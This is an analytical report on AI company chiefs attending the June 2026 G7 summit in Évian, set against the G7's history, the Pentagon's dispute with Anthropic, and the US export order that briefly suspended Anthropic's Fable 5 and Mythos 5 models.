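# AI company chiefs at the June 2026 G7 summit and the claim that they now rank with heads of state

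## The G7 and its earlier dealings with companies

On 17 June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several smaller AI companies had a working lunch with G7 leaders in Évian-les-Bains, France. Three days later the American news outlet Axios wrote in *New global order* (2026) that the companies "are now the equivalent of nation-states". The question is whether this parity claim is true, or whether the G7 had simply invited business leaders to a meeting, as it had before.

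Sam Altman runs OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Demis Hassabis, a Nobel laureate, runs Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, so Hassabis came to Évian as the head of one part of a much larger company.

### How the G7 works

The Group of Seven is a yearly meeting of the leaders of the United States, Canada, Japan and four European countries: Britain, France, Germany and Italy. The presidents of the European Council and the European Commission take part for the European Union. The summits began in 1975. Russia joined in the late 1990s, making the group the G8. The group became the G7 again in 2014, when the other members suspended Russia for annexing Crimea.

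The G7 has no founding treaty and no power to bind anyone, including its own members. Its summits produce declarations in which the leaders promise to do things, mostly in their own countries. Each leader has a personal envoy, called a sherpa, and the sherpas negotiate much of the wording before the leaders arrive.

G7 commitments may matter even though nobody can enforce them. The G7 Research Group, a team at the University of Toronto, scores how far members keep their summit commitments. In *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, the group's John Kirton (2026) put members' compliance with the commitments on AI and quantum computing from the 2018 and 2025 summits at 74%, with the United States at 76%. That is a respectable record, but the score doesn't measure how demanding the commitments were.

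This affects how much attending a summit shows about a company chief's standing. During the meetings, a president and a company chief can both do little except try to persuade the others. But only the leaders adopt the declarations and head governments that can turn a promise into law.

The presidency of the group rotates, and the host sets the agenda, as the Obama Presidential Library explains in *G8 Summit Camp David 2012*. The host also draws up the guest list. Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Executives Plan to Attend G7 Summit* (2026) that the French president's office had released the names of the executives for Évian. President Emmanuel Macron invited Altman personally, according to Behram (2026) in *The Company They Keep*. G7 summits routinely include guests. Besides the members, the G7 Research Group (2026) listed five partner countries for Évian, three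 invited countries and three international organisations, among them the International Monetary Fund. It listed the business leaders at the AI lunch under a separate heading from the visiting heads of state.

Companies normally approach the G7 through the Business 7, the recognised lobby group of the seven countries' main business federations. Unions, NGOs and women's groups have similar bodies. The Business 7 met in Paris on 10 June 2026 and adopted a joint statement for the Évian summit, as Agence Europe reported in *Trade barriers, security of supply, financial stability*. Kirton explains that when the group's delegates meet the leaders, they push a long list of recommendations they have already negotiated among themselves.

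Individual executives came closer to taking part in a summit in 2024, when President Joe Biden and the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, co-hosted a side event on infrastructure investment at the Apulia summit in Italy. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) named Larry Fink of the investment company BlackRock and Satya Nadella of Microsoft among the participants. The other G7 leaders also attended, but the event was not a summit session. In the Italian Government's *G7 Partnership for Global Infrastructure and Investment Side Event Co-Chair Statement* (2024), the two hosts placed the meeting "on the sidelines", and the G7 Research Group counts their statement among the Apulia documents that were not issued in all the leaders' names.

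The AI lunch at Évian was a formal session, meaning that it was on the summit's own programme and the leaders attended it as the G7. The French G7 Presidency's *Program for the 2026 G7 Evian Summit* (2026) lists it with the sessions on Ukraine and the Middle East. The lunch was the last item, beginning at 12:30, and the summit closed at 14:30, so the leaders had no later session in which to act together on what they had heard.

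### Deauville, 2011

Fifteen years earlier another French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, had tried much the same thing. As host of the 2011 G8 in the Normandy resort of Deauville, he put the internet on the leaders' agenda and asked the industry to hold its own forum first. More than 1,500 people attended the resulting e-G8 in Paris on 24 and 25 May, which sponsors paid for and Maurice Lévy of the advertising group Publicis chaired. On 26 May a delegation met the leaders in Deauville for an hour. The Toronto researchers, then called the G8 Research Group, had expected eight internet leaders (*The Deauville Summit Schedule*, 2011). The organisers' press release (e-G8 Forum, 2011) lists six: Lévy himself, Eric Schmidt of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, Hiroshi Mikitani of the Japanese online retailer Rakuten, Yuri Milner of the investment firm Digital Sky Technologies and Stéphane Richard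 of France Telecom-Orange.

Sarkozy wanted governments to start discussing global minimum standards for what France called a "civilised internet". The companies mostly wanted to avoid regulation. Schmidt argued that governments should consider regulating only where technology offered no solution, and told Sarkozy that the industry would "move more quickly than any one of the governments", according to *IT Industry Sends Mixed Message To The Group Of 8 In Deauville* (Ermert, 2011). At the summit, Schmidt and Zuckerberg warned that new rules on copyright or privacy could hold back innovation and free expression, according to *Zuckerberg tells G8 summit not to get tangled up in the web* (The Irish Times).

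The delegation was milder in its formal message. It asked for policies that would encourage investment and give every citizen free, fast and safe access to the internet, and it admitted that the forum had not agreed about regulation. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig advised the G8 leaders to be suspicious whenever established companies asked for regulation, since "their job is not the same as your job". Civil society groups, whom the organisers had left out, sent Sarkozy a letter of protest.

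There were signs of deference to the technology industry that afternoon. The Bangkok Post's *Internet bosses tell G8 to ensure world access to internet* described Zuckerberg, then 27, as the star attraction. Chancellor Angela Merkel of Germany chatted about the film of his life, and he remained seated when the British prime minister, David Cameron, introduced himself.

It led to a section on the internet in the G8's *Deauville Declaration* (2011). Parts of the section suited the companies. The leaders wrote that private investment in the internet needs a "favourable, transparent, stable and predictable environment" and called arbitrary censorship unacceptable. But they also recommitted to "effective action" against violations of intellectual property rights online, which was closer to Sarkozy's position than to Zuckerberg's. The leaders noted in the preamble that they had agreed on these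 principles "in the presence of some leaders of the Internet economy" (G8, 2011).

The companies' hour with the leaders seems to have changed very little in the internet chapter. A German government spokesperson told Ermert that the chapter had passed "as negotiated", and Raegan MacDonald of the digital rights group Access Now said that the G8 papers "were all ready before". On the day of the meeting, reporters from the news agency AFP had already seen a draft with the phrase "creating an environment in which the Internet can flourish in a balanced manner". The final preamble has exactly those words, which is a further small piece of evidence. The companies may well have influenced the text earlier, through ordinary lobbying in national capitals.

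Lévy had announced that the gathering would become an annual event, but it did not. At the next summit, in the United States in 2012, the leaders did not mention digital matters in their communiqué, according to *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation*, in the publication G7 France: The Évian Summit.

### From Hiroshima to Paris, 2023 to 2025

G7 leaders first gave AI major attention at Charlevoix, Canada, in 2018, where they made 24 commitments on it, as Davies (2024) recounts in *Italy's G7 2024 Presidency, AI Safety and the Debate on Its Future*. In 2019, under an earlier French presidency, online platforms joined the G7 digital ministers for a working lunch on online harms, a partial precedent for Évian at the level of ministers rather than leaders.

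The most substantial work was the Hiroshima AI Process, which began under Japan's presidency and was named after the May 2023 summit. It produced guiding principles and a code of conduct, both voluntary, for organisations that develop advanced AI. The leaders issued a statement on the process in October 2023, and their digital ministers followed in December with a wider policy framework. A later reporting framework let companies explain publicly how they were applying the code.

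In this arrangement, governments write the standards and companies decide whether to follow them, so the companies have considerable freedom but no place among the leaders. Officials updated the reporting framework in May 2026, but the leaders' texts from Évian a month later did not mention the process, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) point out in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a briefing for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank.

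At the June 2024 summit in Apulia, the leaders held a separate session on AI, and Meloni chose Pope Francis as its guest. She hoped his presence would contribute to an ethical framework for AI. The Vatican had issued its own call for AI ethics in 2020. Nadella, whose company was one of the largest in the field, attended the summit's side event on infrastructure instead.

By then, executives and heads of government were meeting about AI outside the G7. Britain brought world leaders and major technology companies together at the first global AI safety summit in November 2023, and South Korea held a smaller one in May 2024. France hosted the next large gathering, the AI Action Summit in Paris, in February 2025. Tanner and colleagues trace the Évian lunch back to the Paris summit, as part of a French strategy of "placing market leaders alongside conventional state power".

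Deauville, the ministers' lunch of 2019 and Évian all took place under French presidencies. That suggests that some of what commentators saw at Évian reflects how French presidents like to run a summit. The companies' increased importance also mattered, since they had to be worth inviting.

### How new Évian was

Tanner and colleagues call the invitation to the AI executives "unprecedented". Kirton, writing the day before the lunch, counts it as the second time G7 leaders had met private-sector representatives in a formal session during a summit, after Deauville. Chan (2026), in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*, an Associated Press report, calls it "rare".

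Kirton is right about the format. The hour at Deauville was scheduled as the second session of the afternoon, and the leaders acknowledged their guests in the declaration itself. "Unprecedented" is therefore wrong if it means that company chiefs had never before sat in a leaders' session. Google and Facebook (now Meta) were represented at both summits. Schmidt represented Google in 2011 and Hassabis did in 2026, while Meta sent its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, to Évian. Deauville also counts against Behram's suggestion that the G7 had until recently treated such people as subjects of regulation and only now courted them, because Sarkozy was doing both at the same time in 2011.

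The word is more accurate if it refers only to AI companies. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) reports that founders and chief executives of AI companies had not attended a working session with G7 leaders before. Behram adds that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had never been at the same G7 summit before.

The guests were also chosen differently. The six at Deauville were delegates, who brought a message they had drafted from a much larger crowd's two-day debate about the internet in general. At Évian each executive represented a company that the French had picked as a leader in AI, and the programme allowed two hours instead of one. The French also took care to spread the invitations across countries. According to Bitter, every G7 country and India had a company at the lunch. The list in *Tech executives attend G7 summit, leaders address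 AI, online safety*, carried by Euronext, includes Mistral AI of France, Cohere of Canada, Sakana AI of Japan and Sarvam AI of India. Bitter takes this spread as a sign that the other members did not want to depend on the United States for AI. That seems plausible, since a host interested only in the most powerful companies could have invited only American ones.

The largest difference was probably in what the governments wanted from their guests. At Deauville, they were deciding how far to regulate services that most of their citizens could already use. Bitter writes that one subject of the Évian session was access to frontier models, the most capable AI models at the time. Five days earlier, the US government had ordered Anthropic to suspend two of them, and the company had shut them down worldwide.

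## The weeks before the summit: the invitations and the order against Anthropic's models

Governments probably wanted the AI executives at Évian because they had come to depend on the companies' products and had little control over them. In the clearest example, from the first half of 2026, the Pentagon was removing Anthropic's models from its systems while other US departments were asking the company for help.

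### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic was already a military supplier when the dispute began. It had been the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks, as Amodei wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), and the Pentagon used Claude for work such as intelligence analysis and simulation. ("Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) The company had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Amodei argued that current models were too unreliable to choose and attack targets with no human involved, but he did not rule out autonomous weapons forever.

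The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wanted no such exceptions. In January 2026 he told the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, according to a court opinion that Bot Mutiny summarised in *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. Amodei refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in Pentagon systems posed "a significant supply chain risk", and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

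President Donald Trump told all federal agencies in a social media post to stop using Anthropic. The Pentagon's designation was narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that it covered only their use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's move against Anthropic, its rival, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

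Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked Trump's directive and one of the designations. In Washington, an appeals court declined in April to suspend the other designation, although it thought the company would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", as Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). So when Amodei travelled to Évian, the Pentagon was still excluding his company. The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said that month that the department was about two-thirds of the way through moving off Anthropic's technology, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government IT.

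Both courts ruled after the summit, and they disagreed. In August, Lin found that the government had acted illegally "to make a public example out of Anthropic". On 25 September, the appeals court upheld the parallel designation two to one. The majority accepted that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that the law did not treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic asked the court to reconsider. On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, still thought the full court would probably rehear the case.

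### Mythos and the two documents of early June

Outside the Pentagon, officials were more worried about hacking. Anthropic's Mythos models are unusually good at finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at this than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. This ability can be used to repair software or break into it, so Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that use it for defence. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) warned of AI that could discover unknown vulnerabilities and run complex cyber operations "with minimal human input".

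From about late April, by Anthropic's account, its staff worked closely with the Treasury, the Commerce Department, the White House cyber and science offices and the security agencies on a federal response. The White House had nearly finished the order in May and had invited top AI executives to a signing, but abruptly postponed it, as Lennett (2026) recounts in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The main sticking point seems to have been how long the government could examine a model before anyone else got it. The May draft allowed up to 90 days and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). On 2 June, Trump signed a version that allowed 30 days.

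The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to build a testing system. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, would use classified tests of cyber ability to decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer could then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before giving other "trusted partners" early access, partly to protect critical infrastructure. The developer and the government would choose these organisations together. The 30 days come before this early access, so the general public might wait longer.

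All of this was voluntary. The order specifies that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic. This did not strictly contradict the order, because the department relied on older export laws, but a company that had read the order in early June would have had little reason to expect it.

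Trump signed the second document, a memorandum to the national security agencies, on 5 June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs them to ensure, through contract terms or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system that US forces depend on, prevent its use, or change it materially without the government's approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies. The memorandum is broadly worded and doesn't name Anthropic or mention usage limits as such.

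Most readers nevertheless connected the memorandum to Anthropic. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, an assessment for the Council on Foreign Relations, Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz both treat it as a product of the Pentagon dispute. Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, describes the government as a large customer for a technology it "cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". He thinks the memorandum settles who controls a system once the military is using it, but not who decides what the system may lawfully do. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, asks what the United States gains by depriving itself of one of the world's leading AI companies.

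The memorandum partly supports Horowitz's point. Agencies may grant waivers of up to a year where they need a company for national security, so whoever drafted it evidently expected some agencies to find a banned supplier hard to replace.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners on Tuesday 9 June. Both were the same underlying model, but Fable had much stronger safeguards against use in cyberattacks. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test those safeguards before the launch.

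Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of them, known as a jailbreak, and the government heard about it. The administration says Amazon raised the problem and Anthropic failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic says the flaw was minor.

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and explained how to apply for a licence, but not why the restriction was necessary. These details come from News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report based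 on a copy of the letter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, confirms that the letter gave no specifics about the security concern.

The letter was an export control that the Commerce Department imposed on Anthropic. Accounts of the episode sometimes call it an executive order, but only the president issues those. Anthropic's word "directive" is accurate. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the technical name is an "is informed" letter, which lets the department tell a particular company, confidentially, that it now needs a licence for something it could previously send abroad freely. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

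#### The legal basis

Lutnick cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a regulation against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

The regulation was an odd choice for an order that applied equally to citizens of US allies such as Canada and Germany. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for fearing misuse by foreign militaries. But it found no precedent for using the regulation to require licences for all foreigners worldwide.

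There was also doubt about whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Under US law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil can count as an export to that person's country, but only if the technology is "released". Fable's users receive answers without seeing the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. A bill before Congress would extend export law to remote access, which suggests to Mayer Brown that existing law does not cover it.

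The government could respond that foreign laboratories can put huge numbers of questions to a model and train their own models on the replies, a method called distillation that Anthropic has often complained about. Access might then amount to slowly giving away the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay disputes this by comparing models to ordinary software. People can, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the regulations do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

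Congress and at least one customer pressed these points while the order was in force. On 18 June two House Democrats and two House Republicans sent Lutnick questions, published as the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same abilities, and whether Anthropic had been offered a chance to fix the problem first. Legion LegalTech, which used Fable and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order beforehand and were not legally required to, according to S&P Global (2026).

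#### Why Anthropic switched the models off for everyone

Under the order, Americans could have kept using both models, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The ban also covered the company's foreign employees, including those working in the United States.

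Business customers made the sorting even harder. Many had built Claude into their own software, so a request might come from an automated program with no identifiable person behind it, or from an American company with foreign staff. Anthropic therefore disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all its customers that night. Its older models stayed available.

Anthropic obeyed the order but objected to it in a statement. It said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do what the government was worried about. The company argued that new releases would stop across the industry if regulators applied the same standard to everyone. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, as long as it used a fair and transparent process set out in law.

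Anthropic, which is not a neutral judge of its own safeguards, later reported that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities that Fable had found in Amazon's test, and that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre considered the safeguards extraordinarily strong. That is fairly good evidence that this flaw was minor. Officials may still have been right to act quickly, since they had to decide within three days of the launch and the underlying model was dangerous without its safeguards.

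#### The talks and the return

Anthropic and the government began talking almost immediately. Officials held video meetings with the company about the security issues, and its technical staff went to the Commerce Department on 15 June, the day the summit opened. Lutnick was travelling to the summit with Trump. The models were still off and the talks unfinished when the leaders met Amodei.

Lutnick made the first concession on 26 June. In a second letter, he allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to its own foreign staff, and to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Anthropic said these were US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick wrote that the company had made "significant progress" and had committed to work with the government on standards for releasing the models. He also reserved the right to change the list "at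 any time". Fable 5, the model that ordinary customers used, stayed under the ban.

Axios reported that one of OpenAI's models had by then gone through government reviews that the company called unsustainable. Mayer Brown noted that on the day of the second letter, another developer initially limited a new model to a small group of partners at the government's request. So the voluntary system of 2 June was already operating in some form before the agencies had finished designing it, and a company might find the official requests hard to refuse.

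Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. The model had been offline for 18 days, by Spencer Fane's count. DW reported that Lutnick, in a letter Reuters saw, tied the decision to Anthropic's agreement to look for security risks and deal with them proactively.

According to Anthropic's more detailed account of the terms, the company had trained an additional filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless requests from programmers. It promised designated government partners expanded early access to any model that substantially advanced abilities relevant to national security, and to the model's safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release. It would also tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks, share intelligence on misuse, and set aside staff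 and computing power for joint research. The 2 June order had only asked companies to provide early access voluntarily. Anthropic agreed to provide it after the government had taken its best product off the market, weeks after the company had filed confidentially for an IPO.

### Allies and technological sovereignty

The other G7 governments were worried about depending on American AI well before 12 June. On 3 June the European Commission published a package on technological sovereignty, the ability to use and control key technology without permission from another country or a company. It proposed support for European-owned chip manufacturing and cloud computing, and a commitment to open-source technology. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said "We can not afford to depend on others" for the technology behind hospitals and energy grids (Scott, 2026, *G7 Summit Set to Kick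 Off Amidst Allies' Widening Rift*).

Canada followed on 4 June with a national AI strategy that combined public investment in infrastructure with closer international alliances. Canada wanted to help "middle powers", countries with some influence but far less than the United States or China, develop an alternative to the largest AI companies. This had already begun on a small scale. Canada and Germany had formed a Sovereign Tech Alliance earlier in the year, and in April the Canadian company Cohere announced it was buying Germany's Aleph Alpha. The EU made its own agreements with South Korea and Brazil in the week before the summit.

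The US government wanted roughly the opposite. Its policy was to get other countries to build on American chips, models and software, often with public financing, so that they would not buy Chinese ones.

The June order made the allies' worry concrete because it exempted no one. Britain's government had helped test Fable's safeguards, but British users still lost access to the model. Axios reported that the shutdown had weakened the cyber capabilities of allies around the world. Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, told Chan that the episode showed how countries "can be put in an extremely vulnerable position" if they lose access to advanced models.

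On his way to Évian, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told reporters in Ireland that what had happened to Anthropic's models showed the need to "build out and diversify". In a speech in Dublin, he said that sovereignty required "unhindered access to AI". These aims differ somewhat. A country can diversify by funding its own companies, as Canada was doing, but in June 2026 it still needed the cooperation of American companies and, after 12 June, of the US government to have unhindered access to the best models. That may be why Carney's government had good reason to meet Altman and Amodei even while promoting Cohere at home.

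### The guest list

The lunch was titled "Ensuring a safe, rapid and effective deployment of artificial intelligence". The word "rapid" fits Scott's expectation that the summit would focus more on the economic benefits of AI than on its dangers. The United States opposed multilateral agreements that might cause it to lose its lead, and Scott predicted that French officials would try to hide the differences.

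The French also invited Black Forest Labs of Germany, Domyn of Italy and Synthesia of the United Kingdom. Black Forest Labs and Synthesia are best known for generating images and video, and neither competed with OpenAI or Anthropic in general-purpose models. Some of the national champions also had commercial reasons to attend. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, told Chan that he was going to the G7 to extend his company's "sovereign AI" partnerships to all the member countries, and the June order must have made those partnerships easier to sell.

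Macron had argued for digital sovereignty for years, and his government had begun making civil servants replace Zoom and Microsoft Teams with a French video conference system. Yet he personally invited Altman, an American. Scott read the invitation as part of a French effort to be seen as Europe's leader in AI. On that reading, Macron wanted Altman there partly for the prestige and investment that OpenAI might bring to France.

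The June order cannot explain the invitation. Anthropic received the order late in the evening of 12 June, French time, and Scott had reported that same day that Macron had approached Altman, in an article that does not mention the order.

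## The lunch of 17 June 2026 and the one-to-one meetings around it

Reporters could not attend the lunch, so the evidence about it is uneven. Photographs show where most of the guests sat. OpenAI released extracts from Altman's speech and briefed the press afterwards, and several leaders and executives described the talks on the record. Nearly everything known about Amodei's proposals comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

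OpenAI talked far more about the meeting than its rivals did. Anthropic declined to comment on it, and Google DeepMind did not immediately answer questions from the broadcaster CNBC, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. So the published accounts probably make Altman look more central than he was.

### Who was there

Reports differ slightly on the number of executives. On 12 June French officials named 11. Reuters' *Tech executives to attend G7 summit as leaders address AI, online safety* carried the names with a warning that the list was "non-exhaustive". Besides Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, they were Alexandr Wang of Meta, Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce, Arthur Mensch of Mistral AI, Aidan Gomez of Cohere, Robin Rombach of Black Forest Labs, Victor Riparbelli of Synthesia, Ren Ito of Sakana AI and Pratyush Kumar of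 Sarvam AI.

The Italian company Domyn was missing from that list, but The Next Web and an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026) both place it at the lunch. That makes 12, the same number of technology leaders that The National, a newspaper in Abu Dhabi, reported as invited. The figure of 11 in Politico's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* may come from the earlier list. The Associated Press wrote of "more than a dozen" AI bosses, but none of these reports names a thirteenth. For Sarvam AI, The National expected the other founder, Vivek Raghavan, but New Kerala's *India’s Sarvam AI Joins G7 Tech Talks in France* (2026) places Kumar at the lunch, as the French had announced.

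There were nearly as many executives as leaders. Macron said at his closing press conference that all the leaders of the G7 and its partner countries had joined the discussion (Macron, 2026, *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*). That comes to 14 people, including the two EU presidents and the leaders of Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea. Trump also brought Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Lutnick, whose letter had taken Anthropic's models offline five days earlier.

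Politico reported that the lunch ran a little over its scheduled two hours. If all 26 leaders and executives had spoken, each would have had about five minutes, enough to make a proposal but not to bargain over it. The Next Web reported that participants described the lunch as a conversation rather than a negotiation.

Kirton had given a reason for such a session the day before. No G7 leader is an expert on AI, he wrote, and Anthropic's Mythos model had shocked all of them by showing how vulnerable their computer systems were. He expected the executives to tell Trump that the United States could not protect itself or stay ahead of China without help from its allies. On that view, the executives were there partly as expert witnesses, though they also had products to sell.

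### The seating

A photograph in Axios shows Trump with Altman on his right and Hassabis on his left. Macron sits between Amodei and Benioff. Semafor reported that President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi of Egypt sat on Altman's other side, and Politico placed Amodei opposite Trump. So the organisers had seated the executives among the leaders instead of giving them their own side of the table.

Axios read this as treatment "as peers". It is good evidence of how the French wanted the companies to look, but weaker evidence of how powerful they are. Benioff had one of the two seats beside the host, though Salesforce is known for software that manages customer records, not for frontier models. The seating plan may also have served ordinary diplomatic purposes, such as keeping Amodei and Trump apart.

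Altman attracted the most attention. Axios reported that people swarmed around him as he came in and that ministers from several countries strained to see him. Zuckerberg had received similar attention at Deauville in 2011. Politico reported that Trump appeared to joke with Altman as the meeting began. Two people who were present told Politico that Trump used part of his remarks to talk about his uncle, an engineer at MIT, and that he also digressed to the ceasefire with Iran.

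### What Altman, Hassabis and Amodei asked for

Altman was the first chief executive to speak, an OpenAI official told Semafor. "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," he told the leaders. *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants*, an AFP report in The Star, quotes extracts in which he left the technology to companies and the rules to "the citizens of the free world". He argued that engineers knew a lot about AI but had no "special wisdom about humanity". He thought the matter was urgent because he expected systems of "astonishing power" within a year or two.

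Altman rejected the parity claim three days before Axios made it, though his own treatment at Évian did much to inspire it. Rejecting it was easy for him, because asking governments for rules does a company little harm until they write one it dislikes. He also told the leaders that OpenAI was an American company and would be "governed by the laws of the United States", while appreciating the sovereignty of the other democracies in the room. That can't have entirely reassured them, since a company that obeys American law would also obey an American order to cut them off, as Anthropic had just done.

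Altman's main proposal was the standards forum, which would establish "globally accepted standards for testing", provide impartial analysis of what AI systems can do and how they might cause harm, and give countries a place to cooperate. None of those tasks includes stopping a company from releasing a model. In May 2023 he and two colleagues at OpenAI had gone further, suggesting that the most powerful AI projects would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with authority to inspect systems, require audits and restrict their use.

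Hassabis also asked for a standards body, but he wanted the United States to lead it, ideally in close cooperation with other democracies. He described the stakes more grandly than Altman did, predicting that in ten or twenty years people would see they had been "standing in the foothills of the singularity". The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI advances so fast that nobody can foresee what follows.

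Amodei's proposals went further into trade and security. According to one of CNBC's sources, he called for structured access to frontier models, which would presumably mean agreed rules on who may use them and under what conditions. He wanted trade in chips and critical components to exclude China. He also asked countries to work together on the dangers of AI in cyber operations, bioterrorism and intelligence. Axios confirmed that he urged the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter", meaning that democracies should stay united against authoritarian governments.

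Two people told CNBC that Amodei and Hassabis both called for a coalition led by the United States, even though its government was still blocking Anthropic's best products. Amodei's proposals suited his company very well. The June order had treated allies and adversaries alike, and structured access would let Anthropic sell to the allies again. Keeping chips from China would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, though Amodei had argued for restrictions on chip sales on security grounds long before the order.

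*Évian 2026* (2026), a policy brief from the Moroccan think tank Policy Center for the New South, contrasts Amodei and Hassabis, who approached AI as a problem of security and alliances, with Altman, whose approach it calls more open and global. The contrast is probably too sharp. Altman did use the word "globally", but his head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, described a narrower forum to reporters that afternoon, one for "the different democratic countries", and said that the United States would lead the process, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules*. That is close to what Hassabis wanted. The clearer division was between Altman and Hassabis, who concentrated on testing, and Amodei, who also wanted governments to agree on who could have the models and the chips.

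Lehane also connected testing with access, and hoped common standards would be a "pathway" to continued access to frontier models. The reasoning seems to be that Washington will have less reason to keep a model from allies if governments agree on how to test it for dangerous abilities and it passes. This would work only if the US government accepted the results. The June order had applied to Fable 5 even though government testers had helped check its safeguards.

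### Carney's comparison

Two of the people who spoke anonymously to CNBC said Carney agreed that the United States could lead such a coalition. Lehane gave a consistent account, saying that other leaders accepted this as well. Carney's office did not immediately respond to CNBC, and none of these accounts includes a quote from another leader promising to follow an American lead.

The OpenAI official told Semafor that Carney had likened the proposed forum to the Financial Stability Board. Carney chaired the board from 2011 to 2018. The leaders of the G20, a larger group of major economies, created it in 2009 in response to the global financial crisis. Its members are finance ministries, central banks, financial regulators and international bodies such as the IMF. They look for weaknesses that could bring down the financial system and agree on standards to address them, such as how much loss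 the largest banks should be able to absorb. The standards aren't legally binding, but members promise to put them into their national rules and review one another's progress.

This would be a fairly modest and practical model for AI. Governments could start without negotiating a treaty, and the standards could still have real effects if national regulators adopted them. But banks are not members of the board, so if governments copied its design closely, they would listen to OpenAI and Anthropic and make the decisions themselves, roughly as Altman had asked.

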